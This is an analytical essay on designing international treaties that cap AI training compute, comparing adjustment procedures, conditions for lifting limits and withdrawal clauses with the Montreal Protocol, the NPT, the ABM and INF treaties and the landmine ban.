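Suppose the members stop all research that reduces the computation needed for training, and an outsider's laboratory publishes a better method. The new method does not affect approved training in member states, because the MIRI draft lets larger runs use only methods on an approved list. But anyone cheating with a small hidden cluster can now train a more capable model on it, so the members have to reduce the number of chips that people may keep unsupervised. The outsider can also train more capable models on its own chips.

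The limits are harder to review if an outsider keeps its training method secret. Under the MIRI draft, a technical body would test models trained in member states, partly to find out whether the limits need changing. Those models use approved methods, so the tests would reveal little about what an outsider can do with the same computation. The technical body would also have to test the outsider's public models and rely on members' intelligence agencies for information about the others.

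Members may also disagree about which way to move the limit. When Japan built larger battleships, the other naval powers raised their limit on battleship size. But if an outsider's progress makes 10^24 FLOP of computation more dangerous, governments worried about losing control of AI will want to lower the limit, while those worried about the outsider's army will want to raise it.

Lowering the limits on training is not always enough. If an outsider published a catastrophically dangerous model that could run on a few chips, members would have to control who runs AI models as well as who trains them. That would be a new obligation, which treaties usually make harder to adopt than a change to a numerical limit.

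### The ozone treaty's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol makes this distinction, and its parties have tightened its limits repeatedly. They assess the controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The technology panel includes engineers from the industries that use the chemicals, so the parties learn which substitutes work.

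Any party can then propose an *adjustment*, which changes the size or timing of the cuts for a chemical that the treaty already covers. The other parties must receive the text six months before the meeting that decides on it. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the official notification, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an *amendment*, which binds only the states that ratify it.

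In 1987 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996. They have always decided by consensus, though the possibility of being outvoted may have made holdouts more flexible.

An AI agreement could copy the ozone treaty's split between adjustments and amendments, but it would need to move faster. An adjustment takes about a year from proposal to effect. If AI progress is threefold a year, the limit would be three times too high by then, and 81 times too high after a full four-year assessment cycle. Progress in AI is also harder to assess than ozone depletion was, because the ozone panels could measure the chemicals in the atmosphere, while estimates of AI progress depend on which models researchers compare.

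### Nuclear review conferences

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no numerical limit that decays, and its reviews are slower and weaker. The parties meet every five years for about four weeks and try to agree on a final document by consensus. Even when they succeed, the document does not change the treaty. Scher and colleagues note that the parties have never amended the treaty and have instead adapted it through these conferences.

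The consensus rule lets any party block the result. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the final document because it set a deadline for a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. Israel, which is not a party to the NPT, also opposed the plan, so a dispute about an outsider helped stop the members from agreeing. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the final document, over passages about a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its troops had occupied. The conference scheduled for April and May 2026 had the same rule.

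The treaty continued to operate after both failures because its main obligations do not depend on the conferences. A FLOP limit would be more vulnerable, because two failed conferences in a row would leave it unchanged for at least ten years. With the appropriate limit falling threefold a year, the unchanged one would be almost 60,000 times too high after ten years.

### The MIRI draft's emergency changes

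Under the MIRI draft, members can change the limit within a day. The technical body tests models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to see what models of that size can now do. Its Director-General can then propose new limits, which either the United States or China can veto. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of unsupervised chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

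Suppose the technical body discovers in March that a new method makes a 10^24 run five times as effective. The Director-General lowers the limit to 2 × 10^23 the same day, and every larger run in member states has to stop. If China refuses to approve the change, the limit returns to 10^24 in April and the runs can start again. It is unclear whether the Director-General could then impose the same cut for another 30 days, or whether a council member could use its general veto over the technical body before the first 30 days are up.

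Scher and colleagues would invite all parties to a review conference every three years, but concede that this may be too slow for AI. Miotti and Wasil's treaty states no voting rule for its yearly conferences and leaves later adjustments to the agency it would create.

| Procedure | Time between reviews, or to make a change | How far the limit drifts at threefold / sixfold a year | Who can block a change |
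|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, emergency change | Immediate | Hardly at all | The United States or China, after 30 days |
| Montreal-style adjustment | About one year | 3 / 6 times | Just over a third of the parties voting, or half of either group |
| Miotti and Wasil's conference | One year | 3 / 6 times | No stated rule |
| MIRI draft, review conference | Three years | 27 / 216 times | The United States or China |
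| NPT conference | Five years | 243 / 7,776 times | Any party |

### Who should be able to block a change?

The MIRI procedure is fast because so few governments have to agree, but it leaves the others without a vote. A Brazilian university could get a training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP approved and then learn that two foreign governments had made it illegal overnight. Under Montreal's rule, Brazil could vote on the change and, if outvoted, would have a year to prepare.

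Scher and colleagues defend the veto as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. This is a good reason to make the limit hard to raise, but the veto also makes it hard to lower. Because the limit weakens as methods become more efficient, a government that wants it looser only has to block every cut. The United States might do this to protect its companies, and China might because more efficient methods help make up for its weaker chips.

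Drafters could make the limit easier to lower than to raise. If the technical body lowered it, the cut would stay in force unless the council agreed to reverse it, while any increase would need the approval of both powers. Similarly, World Trade Organization members adopt a panel's ruling in a dispute unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. The limit could also fall automatically by a factor of three each year unless members voted to stop it. Under either rule, a veto would favour caution. But a great power that could not stop a cut might refuse to sign, or might leave.

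Domestic law may also be an obstacle. In 2006 an American appeals court held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties about exemptions for a pesticide were not binding law in the United States, partly because it doubted that Congress could hand such power to an international body. The case did not concern adjustments, but an American company that an international official ordered to stop a training run would probably go to court, and 30 days might pass before a judge decided. Congress could reduce this risk by passing a law in advance that sets out how an American regulator should apply changes to the limit.

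### Finke's conditions for lifting a limit

Most proposals for an AI limit assume that it will eventually end. Finke calls a condition for raising the limit a *relaxation condition*, and imagines a series of gradual increases until the limit no longer matters. He judges seven types of condition by four tests, listed here from most to least important in his view.

- *Accuracy*: whether the condition captures the real level of risk, even when people try to manipulate it.
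- *Preservation of sovereignty*: whether a government that changes its mind still has a plausible way out.
- *Verifiability*: whether everyone can tell when the condition has been met.
- *Precedent*: whether earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition, so the limit lasts until all parties agree to end it | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
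| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events, which let one state withdraw | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness, such as safety research | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

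These are one researcher's judgements. Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his text but as medium in his table. His grade for incidents also looks generous, because he writes that a period without incidents under a limit is weak evidence that AI would stay safe without the limit.

### How people could game the conditions

If an agreement sets no condition for ending a limit, ending it requires every party's consent. A state that benefits from the limit, perhaps because it would fall behind without it, can refuse long after the danger has passed, or ask for something in return for consenting.

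Anyone who wants to keep the limit could sabotage an incident test by causing an incident, and developers who want the limit lifted could fail to report theirs. An outsider might have the strongest motive to cause one, since every extra year that members hold back gives outsiders time to catch up. The test would also need a threshold for how serious an incident must be to count, because a rule that required no incidents would probably never be met. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors.

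If the limit can rise only once a global AI project exists, any state that the project needs as a member can delay the increase for everyone by staying out. Governments may also fear the project, because it could become more powerful than any of them.

Progress in preparedness is the only condition that Finke grades high for accuracy, but experts first have to decide what counts as progress. Members could ask a council of experts to estimate the overall risk of catastrophe, but governments would fight over who sits on it. Members could instead set narrower technical tests, but developers would learn to pass them. Finke describes one case in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but when anyone could try, several people did so within five days.

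The agency proposed in Miotti and Wasil's draft would research how to control very powerful AI, and could also lift the limit if it found "compelling evidence" that such systems could be built and used safely. It would be judging its own work, so a separate panel with no stake in the research would be a better judge.

### What happens when time runs out?

Under Finke's five-year plan, the limit would start at once, and the parties would have to agree later on the conditions for raising it. Those conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The plan is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research before they agreed on cuts, except that Finke's plan starts with the restrictions.

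A temporary limit gives governments time to learn, and a state that would never accept a permanent limit might accept one of five years. But a government that wants the limit to end can reject every proposed condition and then reject the extension. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen subset of parties might be enough, which would help only if the subset excluded the blocking government. Under the MIRI draft, the limit has no end date, and either the United States or China can veto any loosening. If the two countries disagreed about the danger for a decade, the limit would end under Finke's plan but stay in place under MIRI's.

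A known end date also encourages developers to prepare for a race. Finke notes that those who expect the agreement to lapse could spend its last years doing so. They could build data centres, use the chips for permitted work such as running existing models, and switch to training on the first day without a limit. If training methods had become three times as efficient each year for five years, a 10^26 FLOP run, which 100,000 H100s could finish in weeks, would be equivalent to a run of about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP using the methods available when the agreement began. A short agreement could end in a larger and more sudden jump in capabilities than the one it prevented, though the members would also have had five years of safety research.

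The race might begin before the end date. If every government is sure that the limit will end in December, none can deter cheating in November by threatening to end it. Each then has a reason to start in November, and so to worry that others will start in October. A real chance of renewal weakens this incentive, because cheating would also put the next term at risk.

The NPT offers a compromise. West Germany and Italy were among the states that did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever, so the 1968 treaty set an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. An AI agreement could run for five years and continue if most members, including at least one of the two leading powers, voted to extend it. Neither power could then end the limit alone, though one that lost the vote might leave the agreement.

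Raising the limit in small steps would reduce the incentive to prepare for a single date. Members could triple it, have the technical body test the new models for six months, and triple it again only if they found nothing alarming. Getting from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP would take five steps, or about two and a half years. The tests would have to catch a dangerous model early, because its developer might be unable to prove that it had deleted every copy. Barnett adds that nobody can yet predict which training run will produce such a model.

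## Have such provisions kept partial agreements together?

A member that cannot get a limit changed may still leave the agreement. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019. Five European states have left the landmine ban since late 2025, and North Korea claims to have left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. In every case except North Korea's, the departing government was worried at least partly about a state the treaty did not bind. None of the four treaties had a safeguarding clause like those in the naval treaties of the 1930s, so a worried member could only comply or leave.

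### The law of leaving

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no rule on leaving, Article 56 allows a state to leave only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state leaving on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice. In *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, Helfer (2019) knows of no international instrument that expressly forbids withdrawal.

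Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The change must be unforeseen, affect an essential basis of the parties' consent, and radically transform what they still have to do. International judges have applied these conditions strictly. Hungary tried to justify ending a treaty under which it was to build a system of dams with Czechoslovakia, arguing that communism had fallen, the project no longer made economic sense, and scientists knew more about the environmental damage. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found that these changes were not radical enough and that the parties could have foreseen new environmental knowledge.

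There is also a presumption against leaving only part of a treaty. Helfer (2010) lists it in *Exiting Custom* among the main legal limits on exit. A state that needs relief from one rule must therefore normally leave the whole treaty, unless the treaty provides a narrower option.

Article 68 lets a government revoke a withdrawal notice before it takes effect. South Africa did this in 2017, after a court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval. Once a notice takes effect, the state has no further duties under the treaty, but it remains responsible for earlier breaches.

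Domestic law can make leaving a treaty harder. Helfer counts 39 countries where the legislature has a say in at least some withdrawals. American presidents need the Senate's approval to ratify a treaty, but they have left treaties on their own authority. In 2023 Congress passed a law to stop a president from leaving NATO without its approval, and it could do the same for an AI treaty.

| Treaty | Who left | Notice required | Date of exit | Stated reason |
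|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | United States | Six months | June 2002 | Missiles that "rogue states" or terrorists might acquire |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | United States | Six months | August 2019 | A Russian breach |
| Landmine ban | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Six months, or longer for a state at war | December 2025 to February 2026 | The threat from Russia |
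| Non-Proliferation Treaty | North Korea | Three months | January 2003, disputed | American hostility and a resolution by nuclear inspectors' governing board |

### Missile defence and the "rogue states"

The 1972 ABM Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that neither would start a nuclear war if it could not defend itself against retaliation. The treaty, according to the text held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, allowed each side up to 100 interceptor missiles within 150 kilometres of its capital. It also allowed a second site near a missile field, but a 1974 protocol limited each side to one site. The treaty banned both countries from defending their whole territory and from testing defences based at sea, in the air or in space.

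By 2001 the American government was worried about countries outside the treaty. North Korea had fired a rocket over Japan in 1998, and Iran and Iraq had missile programmes. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect six months later, according to FAS, an American scientists' group. Russian Life quotes him as saying that the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from terrorists and rogue states. The withdrawal clause required "extraordinary events" that had jeopardised the country's supreme interests, but each party could decide for itself whether this had happened.

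The treaty had a procedure for dealing with new threats. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear dangers, a joint commission was supposed to consider changes in the strategic situation and proposals to amend the text. But any amendment needed Russian consent. In 2000 the Clinton administration asked Russia to allow 100 interceptors in Alaska, where they could protect the United States from a North Korean missile, and Russia refused.

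A narrower clause could have let either party build a limited defence against an outsider, with up to 100 interceptors at a site of its choice. This might have been enough for the United States, which by 2017 had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than half the treaty's limit for one site. But Bush wanted more freedom than that. He wanted to test defences at sea and in the air, which Russia feared might eventually work against its own missiles. *The United States' Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* (2002) quotes his objection to any treaty that prevented the country from addressing current threats or pursuing promising technology. A clause limited to the stated threat would have removed his best public argument for leaving, but he might have left anyway.

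Russia reacted mildly at first. President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but not a threat, and the two countries had already signed a new treaty on nuclear warheads in May 2002. Russia did abandon START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never taken effect. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defence. A member's response to an outsider can therefore worry another member years later, even if it was not meant to.

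### Intermediate-range missiles, with China outside

The INF Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had three years, according to extracts in the Los Angeles Times (1987), and they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

China never joined the treaty, and it built hundreds of missiles of the types the treaty banned. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95% of China's land-based missile force would have broken the treaty if China had been a party. Russia had complained since the 2000s that its neighbours could build such missiles and it could not. In 2007 the United States and Russia jointly invited other countries to join, but China had little interest because it would have had to scrap most of its missiles.

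The United States formally justified leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by saying that Russia had tested and deployed a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. President Trump also complained about China when he announced in October 2018 that he intended to leave. It is hard to know how much each reason counted. Sixteen days after its withdrawal took effect, the United States tested a land-based missile with a range the treaty had banned, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, which suggests that China was a large part of the reason for leaving.

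In 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a narrower rule that would have removed the missiles from Europe but let each side keep 100 warheads elsewhere, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones at home. They dropped the idea in 1987, partly because the launchers were mobile and a total ban was easier to check. An exception for Asia might have reduced the pressure from China three decades later, but it would not have addressed the Russian missile. The United States could also already aim at China from ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not restrict. So a safeguarding clause would probably not have saved the INF Treaty.

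Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as an agreement of unlimited duration that ended because members left. Russia had promised not to deploy such missiles before the United States did, but in 2025 it said it no longer considered itself bound by that promise.

### Landmines on the Russian border

The landmine ban, signed in Ottawa in 1997, forbids its members to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. It had about 165 parties by 2025, but Russia, the United States and China were not among them. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, joined between 2003 and 2012, when they were less worried about an invasion. Finland destroyed about a million mines.

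In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland's government followed two weeks later. They said that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown greatly and that their armies needed every possible means of defence. All five parliaments agreed. Russia had used mines heavily in Ukraine, so this is the clearest of the four cases in which members left because of what an outsider did.

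Under an unusual rule in the treaty, if a state is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. The drafters wanted to stop members from leaving just when they were most tempted to lay mines. But a government that thinks it may need mines in a war has to leave in peacetime, before it knows whether the war will come. Ukraine, already at war, could not withdraw, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no provision for this, and several parties objected.

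A narrower clause could plausibly have kept the five in the treaty. It might, for example, have let a member store mines, and lay them in marked fields on its own territory, if an outsider invaded a neighbouring state. The five could then have remained bound by the bans on exporting mines and the duties to clear old ones. But such a clause would have contradicted the idea on which campaigners had built the ban, that no military need justifies these weapons. During the final negotiations in 1997, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join.

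Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty and criticised the withdrawals, and about 160 other states also stayed. An exit by five members does not break up an agreement of this size, but most of the remaining members do not have a hostile army on their border.

### North Korea's disputed exit

North Korea announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after inspectors asked to see two sites that it had not declared. It suspended the notice that June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed to be out the next day, because it had already served all but one day of the three months. (Finke gives the notice period as six months, but Article X of the treaty says three.)

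Many other parties rejected this reasoning. If the 1993 suspension had cancelled the notice, North Korea had to give notice again and explain which extraordinary events threatened it. The treaty has no body that can decide such a dispute. At a meeting of the parties in 2003, the chairman avoided the question by keeping North Korea's nameplate himself. The American government still considers North Korea in breach of the treaty.

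The legal status made little difference to the weapons programme. North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions that did not stop further tests. A safeguarding clause would not have helped, because North Korea was trying to end inspections and no outsider had exceeded a limit. North Korea might even have used the clause as another excuse.

North Korea also left with the reactor, technical knowledge and plutonium it had acquired as a member. This problem would be worse for an AI agreement if members could use their chips for approved work and then leave with them.

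### What studies of many treaties find

Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but political scientists have studied larger samples. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, finds that 70% of a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations contain a withdrawal provision, but only 19% contain an escape clause. Under most of these agreements, a government with a temporary problem can therefore legally withdraw but cannot get a temporary release.

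*The Continent of International Law*, the book that contains Koremenos's chapter, argues that withdrawal clauses vary systematically in how much notice they require and how long a member must wait before using them. Lawyers often assume instead that negotiators copy these clauses from older texts without much thought. According to Helfer's summary of the findings, treaties more often require long notice when each state is tempted to break the rules while others obey. Long waiting periods before anyone may give notice are more common when the worry is that a government will abandon its own earlier promise.

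The Paris Agreement has both a waiting period and a notice period. No state could give notice of withdrawal in the first three years, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until November 2020, the day after he lost the election. President Biden brought it back three months later. The wait worked that time because it lasted almost until the change of government, but it had expired when Trump returned to office in 2025, and he needed to give only a year's notice.

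Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examine the notice periods of 86 agreements. By Finke's calculation, four months is at the 28th percentile, so roughly seven in ten agreements require at least that much notice. Their work also supports the argument in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) that a right to leave and a long notice period should both make states more willing to join. The right to leave insures a state in case other members leave or circumstances change, and long notice protects it from another member's sudden departure. However, long notice also weakens the insurance, because the state itself must wait to leave.

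In earlier work, Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, so withdrawal is unusual but not extraordinary. He also notes that some governments threaten to leave in order to get a change. His example is the International Labour Organization, to which the United States gave two years' notice in the 1970s. The United States left in 1977 and returned in 1980, although Helfer writes that the organisation changed its policies and the United States stayed. The threat therefore looks less effective than in his account, though not useless.

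*The Breakdown of International Treaties* reports that treaties governments agreed by overwhelming consensus have often turned out fragile, while those that came out of bitter disagreement have often lasted. Perhaps only governments that strongly want a contested treaty join it. If so, a small AI agreement among convinced members might last longer than a broad one that nobody opposed.

### Why the studies cannot easily show cause

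States write exit and escape clauses where they already expect trouble, which makes the effect of the clauses very hard to measure. Suppose 50 treaties are risky and 50 are safe. A risky treaty collapses 40% of the time without an escape clause and 20% of the time with one, while a safe treaty collapses 4% of the time. If drafters put the clause in all the risky treaties and none of the safe ones, ten treaties with the clause collapse and two without it. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that escape clauses made collapse five times as likely, when they had halved the risk.

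Researchers can adjust for visible differences between treaties, such as subject or number of members. They can seldom measure what negotiators privately feared, and they cannot observe treaties that failed because a government refused to sign without a way out.

The wording of an exit clause explains little on its own about whether a treaty lasts. The ABM, INF and Non-Proliferation treaties and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons all let a member withdraw only if "extraordinary events" jeopardise its supreme interests. The ABM and INF treaties have ended, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lost at most one member and the two conventions have lost none. The two treaties that ended required longer notice of withdrawal than the other three agreements, but they had only two sides, so a single departure ended them.

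Keeping every member is also a poor measure of success, because a government that can cheat undetected has no need to withdraw. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention at the start and never left, but it ran a large secret biological weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992.

### Withdrawal clauses in the AI drafts

| Draft | Notice | What the leaver must do |
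|---|---|---|
| Finke | Four months | Point to extraordinary events |
| Miotti and Wasil | Six months | State the extraordinary events to the UN Secretary-General |
| Scher and colleagues | Twelve months | Point to extraordinary events, and give up or disable its AI chips and chipmaking equipment |

Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty copies the usual arms-control withdrawal clause, letting a state leave after six months' notice. A state that left would keep all its data centres and could start a training run above the cap as soon as the notice period ended.

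Scher and colleagues try to prevent this. During the twelve months, the departing state must cooperate with inspectors until they can certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines to places the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it could still face the draft's protective actions, up to military strikes. Scher and colleagues write that these conditions go beyond any they readily found in earlier treaties. The closest precedents are probably the "survival clauses" in investment treaties, which protect existing foreign investors for ten to twenty years after a state leaves.

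The surrender rule deals with the North Korean problem on paper, but it would bind the strongest members least. A small country might hand over its chips if the United States and China both insisted. But if the United States decided to leave, it would have to give up control of chips worth hundreds of billions of dollars, under arrangements that China could veto. A government frightened enough to leave would almost certainly keep them. Scher and colleagues recognise this difficulty and mention stronger devices, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's clusters, or new chips that would need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Their draft includes neither, and both would require each power to trust the other not to use them in a crisis.

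This clause also does not help a member that leaves because of an outsider. The member would be free of the limit after a year but would have no large clusters with which to respond. Scher and colleagues intend this because they want members to stop the outsider rather than copy it.

Finke's clause has the opposite purpose. It is meant to let members stay ahead of an outsider that starts building a data centre. He sets the notice period at four months to match the fastest completed frontier facility, although the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months. The four-month facility seems to be xAI's first site in Memphis, which had about 100,000 chips running after 122 days in 2024. The company saved time by using an existing factory and bringing in gas turbines for power, and an outsider could do the same.

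Finke's reasoning works only if members notice the construction immediately. If they take two months to notice and then give four months' notice, the outsider's site will have been running for two months before they are free. Finke also assumes a limit roughly equal to what one data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, as in the other two drafts, an outsider would not need to build anything. A run ten times over that limit takes 5,000 H100s two months, and many existing data centres could hold that many. The outsider could finish two such runs during a four-month notice period. Finke warns that four months may be too long if small facilities are enough to matter.

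### How much time does a lead give?

The notice period also has to fit the gap between members and outsiders. Finke uses a seven-month American lead over China, a figure from the research group Epoch AI. It is an average since 2023, and the gap has ranged from about four months to 14 in that time. If the United States stopped and China, outside the agreement, continued at its usual pace, China would take seven months to reach the level at which the United States stopped.

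| Notice period | If the US gives notice at once | If it waits two months |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | Free three months before China draws level | Free one month before |
| Six months | Free one month before | Free one month after |
| Twelve months | Free five months after | Free seven months after |

On these numbers, no American government would want to accept twelve months' notice if China were outside the agreement. If China is a member and the nearest outsider is about two years behind, as Scher and colleagues guess, twelve months' notice would still leave about a year to spare.

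An outsider could shorten the gap by downloading an open model better than its own. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best models with published weights trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. That estimate is a year old, and the gap changes with each large release. The outsider would still need chips and skilled people to improve on the downloaded model. But a country that looks two years behind on its own work might be able to run models that are only months behind, and members would have to calculate their lead from those models. Members could keep the gap from closing further by stopping their own developers from publishing new weights.

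Researchers can measure these gaps only between models they can test, so the gaps would not reflect a secret military project or a model that an American company had trained but not released.

### Could a partial AI agreement hold?

MIRI's governance team argues that an agreement can work without every country joining. If the coalition controls nearly all the advanced chips, an outsider lacks the means to do a large training run, and members can detect and disrupt any attempt.

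David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, thinks the necessary coalition is impossible. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him saying on Fox News that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He was contrasting China with the Soviet Union, whose nuclear promises the United States could check. He also said China had already rejected slowing down.

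The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because MIRI's partial agreement includes China and Sacks argues that China would not be a reliable member. If he is right, MIRI's argument does not apply, because a coalition without China would control much less of the chip supply over time and China would be only months behind it.

Sacks's argument is stronger for a low limit than for a high one. By the arithmetic above, a training run of 10^25 FLOP needs only a building that would not attract attention, so either China or the United States could hide one. A run of 10^26 FLOP in a month would take about 100,000 H100s and 140 megawatts, and the power lines and cooling equipment at a site of that size are visible to satellites. Spreading the chips over many small sites would make the run harder to spot, but slower and more complicated. Inspectors could probably enforce a high limit that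 only stopped both countries from racing far ahead, though they would still have to find out what the chips at a large, known site were being used for.

His comparison with the Cold War also leaves out how verification came about. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory for decades, but under the INF Treaty American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Governments may therefore be able to negotiate access that looks impossible at the start. The treaty also shows the limits of such access. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned, and Russia's disputed missile appeared afterwards. By the American account, Russia was flight-testing the missile by 2008, but the United States did not publicly accuse Russia until 2014, which would be too late to be useful for AI.

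A weakness of the MIRI draft is that the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. A member that suspects a hidden site in another member's territory can request a *challenge inspection*, and the host must then give access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve the inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but there an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that convention's council vote against it within 12 hours. Copying that rule would help, although a two-member council would need a different way to count votes. Even so, no party to the chemical convention has ever requested a challenge inspection.

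Verification only has to reveal Chinese cheating early enough for the United States to respond before it loses its lead. If the United States had a seven-month lead and needed a month to restart its own training, it would have to detect the cheating within about six months. It could then suspend the treaty over a serious breach, without waiting out a withdrawal notice period. Sacks would have to show that China could hide a large project for more than six months, but he gave no evidence of this. Better algorithms or a smaller lead would shorten the time available.

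His claim that China has rejected a slowdown is only partly supported. The Chinese foreign ministry criticised Amodei's September essay, which combined a slowdown with chip controls. But Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a Beijing conference that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. An account linked to Chinese state media said substantive talks could start only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies. Neither these statements nor the remarks after the Shenzhen meeting in November commit China to a limit.

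An AI agreement that only matched the Non-Proliferation Treaty's record would fail by MIRI's own standard. MIRI's team would ideally like participation at least as wide as that treaty's, and it cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with countries that pursue dangerous technology. Yet North Korea got nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions, and India, Pakistan and Israel have them too. The world has so far survived these four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty, but MIRI thinks a single superintelligence project outside an AI agreement could kill everyone.

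The team's best reply is that advanced chips are easier to control than uranium. Many countries have uranium ore, but only a handful of companies can make the best chips. This is a real advantage, but it may not last, and MIRI itself says that waiting makes the agreement harder because algorithms and hardware keep improving. Unlike the nuclear treaty, the draft also relies on force as a last resort.

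Rival groupings could weaken the coalition before it begins. In July 2026 China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. The United States leads a separate group, Pax Silica, which works on AI supply chains with countries including Japan, Britain and Australia. A country would have nowhere else to buy chips if both powers pressed it to join a limit, but if each power is recruiting its own partners, the country can stay outside any limit and let the two compete for its business.

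China also has its own reason to doubt that the United States would stay in an agreement. Inspectors can check what is in an American data centre, but they cannot check whether the next president will withdraw. The United States has left the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and, twice, the Paris Agreement, each time in the way the treaty allowed.
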